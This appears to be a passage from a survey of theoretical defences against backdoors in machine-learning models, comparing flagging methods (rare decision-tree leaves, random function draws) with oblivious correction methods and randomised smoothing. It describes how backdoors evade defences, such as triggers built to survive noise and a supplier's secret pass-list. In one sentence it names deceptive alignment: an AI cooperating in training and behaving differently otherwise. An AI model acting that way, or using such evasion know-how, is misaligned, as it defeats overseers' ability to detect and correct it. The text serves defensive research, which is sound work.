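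They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, though they find it plausible that trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. A large region between the learnable classes and general circuits remains unexplored. For example, it is unknown whether circuits of logarithmic depth have an efficient defence. Under a standard assumption, these circuits aren't efficiently learnable, so any such defence would have to do something other than relearn the model.

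### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Decision trees have such a defence. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If every input is equally likely and the tree checks k different bits on the way to a leaf, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reach that leaf. The defender follows the suspicious input through the tree and raises an alarm if it lands in a leaf that very few inputs reach.

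Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender will accept a 1% failure rate. The defender flags any leaf that receives at most 0.01/1,000 of the inputs, or one in 100,000. The path to such a leaf tests at least 17 different bits. Honest trees rarely cause alarms, because even 1,000 such leaves would together receive at most 1% of inputs.

The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with the trigger x* in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a share ε of all inputs. Their share is also at least the product of the two leaves' shares. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, at least one of the leaves must therefore receive less than one input in 100,000. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to land in a leaf that small in the original tree, so the small leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, which is why the method catches triggers.

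This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the model computed its answer. They are interested in it partly because they worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it recognises training and to behave differently otherwise. Deceptive alignment may involve no attacker, and nothing makes the trigger random. Relearning the model is also an unsatisfying defence there, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They hope a mechanistic defence would carry over better to this case.

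Neural networks don't have leaves, and an obvious substitute, looking for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of signals, fails even for simple logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1, and also on a single trigger input. On random inputs, every gate receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any one gate. A defender could expose the trigger by first simplifying the formula, but nobody has a general method for doing so.

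Christiano and colleagues also describe an alternative to relearning. The defender draws one function at random from those that behave similarly to the supplied model, favouring the most similar, and checks whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input. The failure rate grows by a logarithmic factor, about 7 in the example with a million and a billion, but the defender needs only one draw, while relearning needs many votes. For a neural network, they suggest approximating the draw by adding random noise to the weights.

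They didn't test this, and there is reason to doubt it, since Hong and colleagues' hand-edited backdoors survived random noise added to the weights. That result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns functions with similar behaviour, while noise produces networks with similar weights. A supplier can design a backdoor that is common among those networks but rare among those functions.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

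Flagging leaves the recipient without an answer in every flagged case. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024; STOC 2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead try to produce a good answer every time. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without needing to detect them.

They start with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, meaning that the results wrap around at n. The program gives the wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y reliably, pick a random number u and compute

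(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. Take 27 + 58 modulo 100. With u = 40, the program adds 67 and 18 and gets 85. With u = 91, it adds 18 and 67 and again gets 85. All three operations are correct with probability 0.85³, or 61%, if the errors are independent. Repeating the calculation with 301 values of u and taking the most common answer gives the wrong result less than once in 2,000 tries. The user never learns which sums P gets wrong.

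The random scattering matters because a malicious programmer could make P wrong on every sum that starts with 27, which is only about 1% of sums modulo 100. The first step would then fail for every u, and so would the vote. A correction method that works against a malicious supplier therefore has to query the model only on inputs that individually look like random draws from the whole range. The supplier can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

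Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by comparison with a clean model that the recipient would be happy to use, such as one the recipient trained. The corrected answers must be nearly the same as the clean model's, whichever accurate model the supplier delivers, even if the supplier knows the method.

This protection requires two conditions. First, the supplied model must be accurate on average, which the recipient can test with labelled examples. Second, the true labels must at least approximately follow a simple pattern of a known kind, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. The second condition is the only security assumption. It depends on the true labels and the inputs, not on the supplied model, so even a supplier who controls every weight can't violate it.

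### Which true labels allow correction

The strongest result covers functions of *n* inputs, each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity patterns, which are products of some of the inputs. For example, the pattern x₁x₃ is +1 when the first and third inputs agree and −1 when they differ. A function is Fourier-heavy if every pattern in its sum has a weight of absolute value at least τ. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

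Suppose τ is 0.3, every input is equally likely, and both the true labels and the supplied model are within a mean squared error of 0.0025 of the appropriate targets. Each weight in the supplied model can then differ from the true one by at most 0.1, so patterns that belong in the sum have a weight of at least 0.2 in the supplied model, and all other patterns have a weight of at most 0.1. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm runs the model on chosen inputs to find every pattern with a weight above a cutoff between these two values. The recipient keeps the list of patterns, discards the supplier's weights, and estimates new ones from their own labelled examples.

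The list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, so it can't carry a backdoor. The recipient also saves work, because finding the right patterns from random examples alone can be very hard. For functions that depend on about log₂ n of the inputs, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find them that way, whereas this method takes polynomial time. However, the theorem requires an extremely accurate classifier, with no more than one mistake in 360,000 when there are 100 inputs.

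The other results correct one answer at a time, and apply when the label is a number that depends on the inputs in an approximately linear way. The inputs have to be spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes. To get the label at a point x*, the recipient does the following:

1. Choose two points on a straight line with x*, using a sampling method that makes each of them, taken separately, equally likely to be anywhere in the region.
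2. Run the model on both points.
3. Draw a straight line through the two answers and extend it to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The supplier may have chosen x* and corrupted the model's answers at and around it, but the recipient never relies on those answers. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs the model has, and the method needs no labelled examples beyond those used to test accuracy. Fitting a new linear model from scratch would take a number of labelled examples proportional to *n*.

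This correction loses precision. In a region with many dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the boundary, so the two points tend to be far from x* and almost equally distant from it. If the distances are 0.98 and 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the nearer point's answer moves the prediction at x* by about 0.1. In general, under the theorem, an error of δ/(20n) in a model with n input variables becomes an error of δ. A model with 100 input variables that is accurate to within 0.001 at most points would give corrected answers accurate only to within 2, and the supplier can choose where in that range each answer falls.

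Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues improve on this for cases where no attacker controls the noise in the labels. The recipient measures any systematic bias on some labelled examples and subtracts it. The error then grows by a factor of about n^0.9, and the average prediction for every input is correct, although the supplier can still affect how widely predictions vary around that average.

For labels that follow a polynomial of degree *k*, the recipient fits a curve through k + 1 points on the line. The error can grow by a factor of around (nk²)ᵏ, which is more than 700 million for n = 100 inputs and k = 3. A recipient who wants the true value and has no labelled examples cannot avoid some growth of this kind. For example, one polynomial of degree 4 in 100 dimensions equals 1 at the centre of a ball but is below 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball's volume. A model that always outputs 0 is accurate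 almost everywhere on the ball, but the recipient cannot learn the value at the centre from its outputs.

Few practical tasks meet these conditions. Photographs aren't spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, and no one has found a simple formula that connects pixels to the label "stop sign". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that a correction method that dropped all assumptions and had to work for every distribution could not in general be much faster than training a new model from random examples. If the labels have no structure, the answer on one input gives no information about any other, so access to the supplier's model is no more useful than a set of labelled examples. These limits apply to recipients who only run the model, and someone who also reads the weights might do better.

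### Why averaging over nearby inputs isn't enough

Randomised smoothing also corrects answers by running the model several times, but on slightly altered versions of the same input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this fails if the supplier corrupts the model's answers all around a chosen input. Their general example of a backdoored model is one that a tax authority buys to pick out fraudulent returns. A malicious supplier could offer to tell each tax evader how to alter their return slightly, perhaps by changing "East 64th Street" to "E 64th St.", so that the model passes it. The supplier could also keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass.

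Smoothing may stop the service, because a very small alteration can't change the average over a much larger neighbourhood. But it can't stop the list, because the supplier can make the model give the wrong answer on every input near a favoured person's return, which makes the average over that neighbourhood wrong too. This hardly changes the model's overall accuracy, because one small neighbourhood contains only a tiny share of all possible returns.

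Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved what smoothing can do in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. They considered a model h whose answers lie between −1 and 1. The smoothed model h̃ averages h over random noise with standard deviation σ in each of the *n* inputs. Then, for any two inputs x and x′,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 ‖x − x′‖ / σ
average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√n.

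The first line holds for every model, even one built maliciously, so no small change to an input can greatly change the smoothed answer. The second line guarantees that smoothing doesn't ruin the model's accuracy, provided that the inputs are spread evenly over a region and the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. Recipients who aren't sure these conditions hold can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

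To choose σ, the recipient has to know how large the trigger might be. Two answers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the first line is useful only if the trigger's size is less than about half of σ. A 4 × 4 black-to-white patch has size 4, so σ would have to be more than 7.7, although a pixel's range is only 1. For an image of 784 pixels, the second line would then allow the average error to grow by up to 431L. Even if L were 0.001, the error could grow by 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1.

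An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their own signature-based backdoor can survive the noise if it uses an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover a message after part of it has changed. The number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the model, but it can still be a burden. By their bound, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% certainty takes about 1,060 runs for each answer, and getting within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

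Adding noise to an input can also help to show whether it contains a trigger. *RPP* (2026) uses this approach and proves that its test catches every trigger that meets a stated condition. The work addresses data poisoning, and its proof relies on an assumption about the classifier that a supplier who sets the weights directly might be able to violate.

### Who chooses the trigger and who chooses the data

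The two theories give the attacker almost opposite powers.

| | Flagging (Christiano and colleagues) | Correcting (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input to attack | Chance | The supplier |
| Who chooses the data and the true labels | The attacker | Nature |
| What the true labels must be like | Exactly match a function in the class | Lie close to a simple function, with some noise allowed |
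| What the recipient uses | The weights, and inputs labelled by the supplied model | The model's answers, and sometimes correctly labelled examples |
| What counts as success | Telling a trigger from an ordinary input | Giving nearly the same answer whichever accurate model arrived |

For most recipients, the correcting column makes the more realistic assumption about the trigger, because a supplier who plants a backdoor normally decides what will set it off. Whether the data come from nature depends on the case. A bank can check the supplier's model against its own records of which loans were repaid. A recipient who downloads a language model often has no independent set of correct answers, and may rely on the supplier's description of what the model is for.

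A supplier who controlled both the trigger and the data would be much harder to resist. The locks example shows that flagging can then be impossible even for a class with VC dimension 1. Correction would lose its one security assumption, because the supplier could choose true labels that have no pattern for correction to exploit.

Requiring labels to match a function exactly is also a stronger condition than it looks. In the flagging game, the original model f is correct by definition, and the defender only has to detect departures from it. If f already contained a backdoor, relearning f would reproduce the backdoor's effects wherever the samples revealed them, and the vote would treat those effects as normal. Correction avoids this problem because it compares the model with the world.

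### Prospects for realistic networks

Neither theory comes with an experiment, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of either kind of method on a modern neural network. The flagging method would need many retrained copies of the model, or a substitute that takes less compute, and nobody has validated such a substitute. The correction methods would need tasks whose true labels have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues name two main directions for further work: finding such structure in real data, and using the model's weights or at least its architecture, since their methods currently use neither.

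Recent theory on a related problem suggests that computing power will matter too. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss study adversarial examples that fool every defender in a given class. They prove that when the gap between the attacker's and the defender's computing resources is quadratic, every learnable classification task has either an attack of this kind or a defence. For tasks that involve generating outputs, this result fails when the gap is smaller than quadratic. The theorem isn't about planted backdoors, but it is a reason not to assume that results about classifiers, which include everything proved so far about flagging triggers, will carry over to models that write text.

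The correction methods above also face a more basic difficulty with language models, because they work only if the recipient can calculate the correct answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Recipients can do this for sums and straight lines but not, as far as anyone knows, for requests to summarise a contract or write a program.
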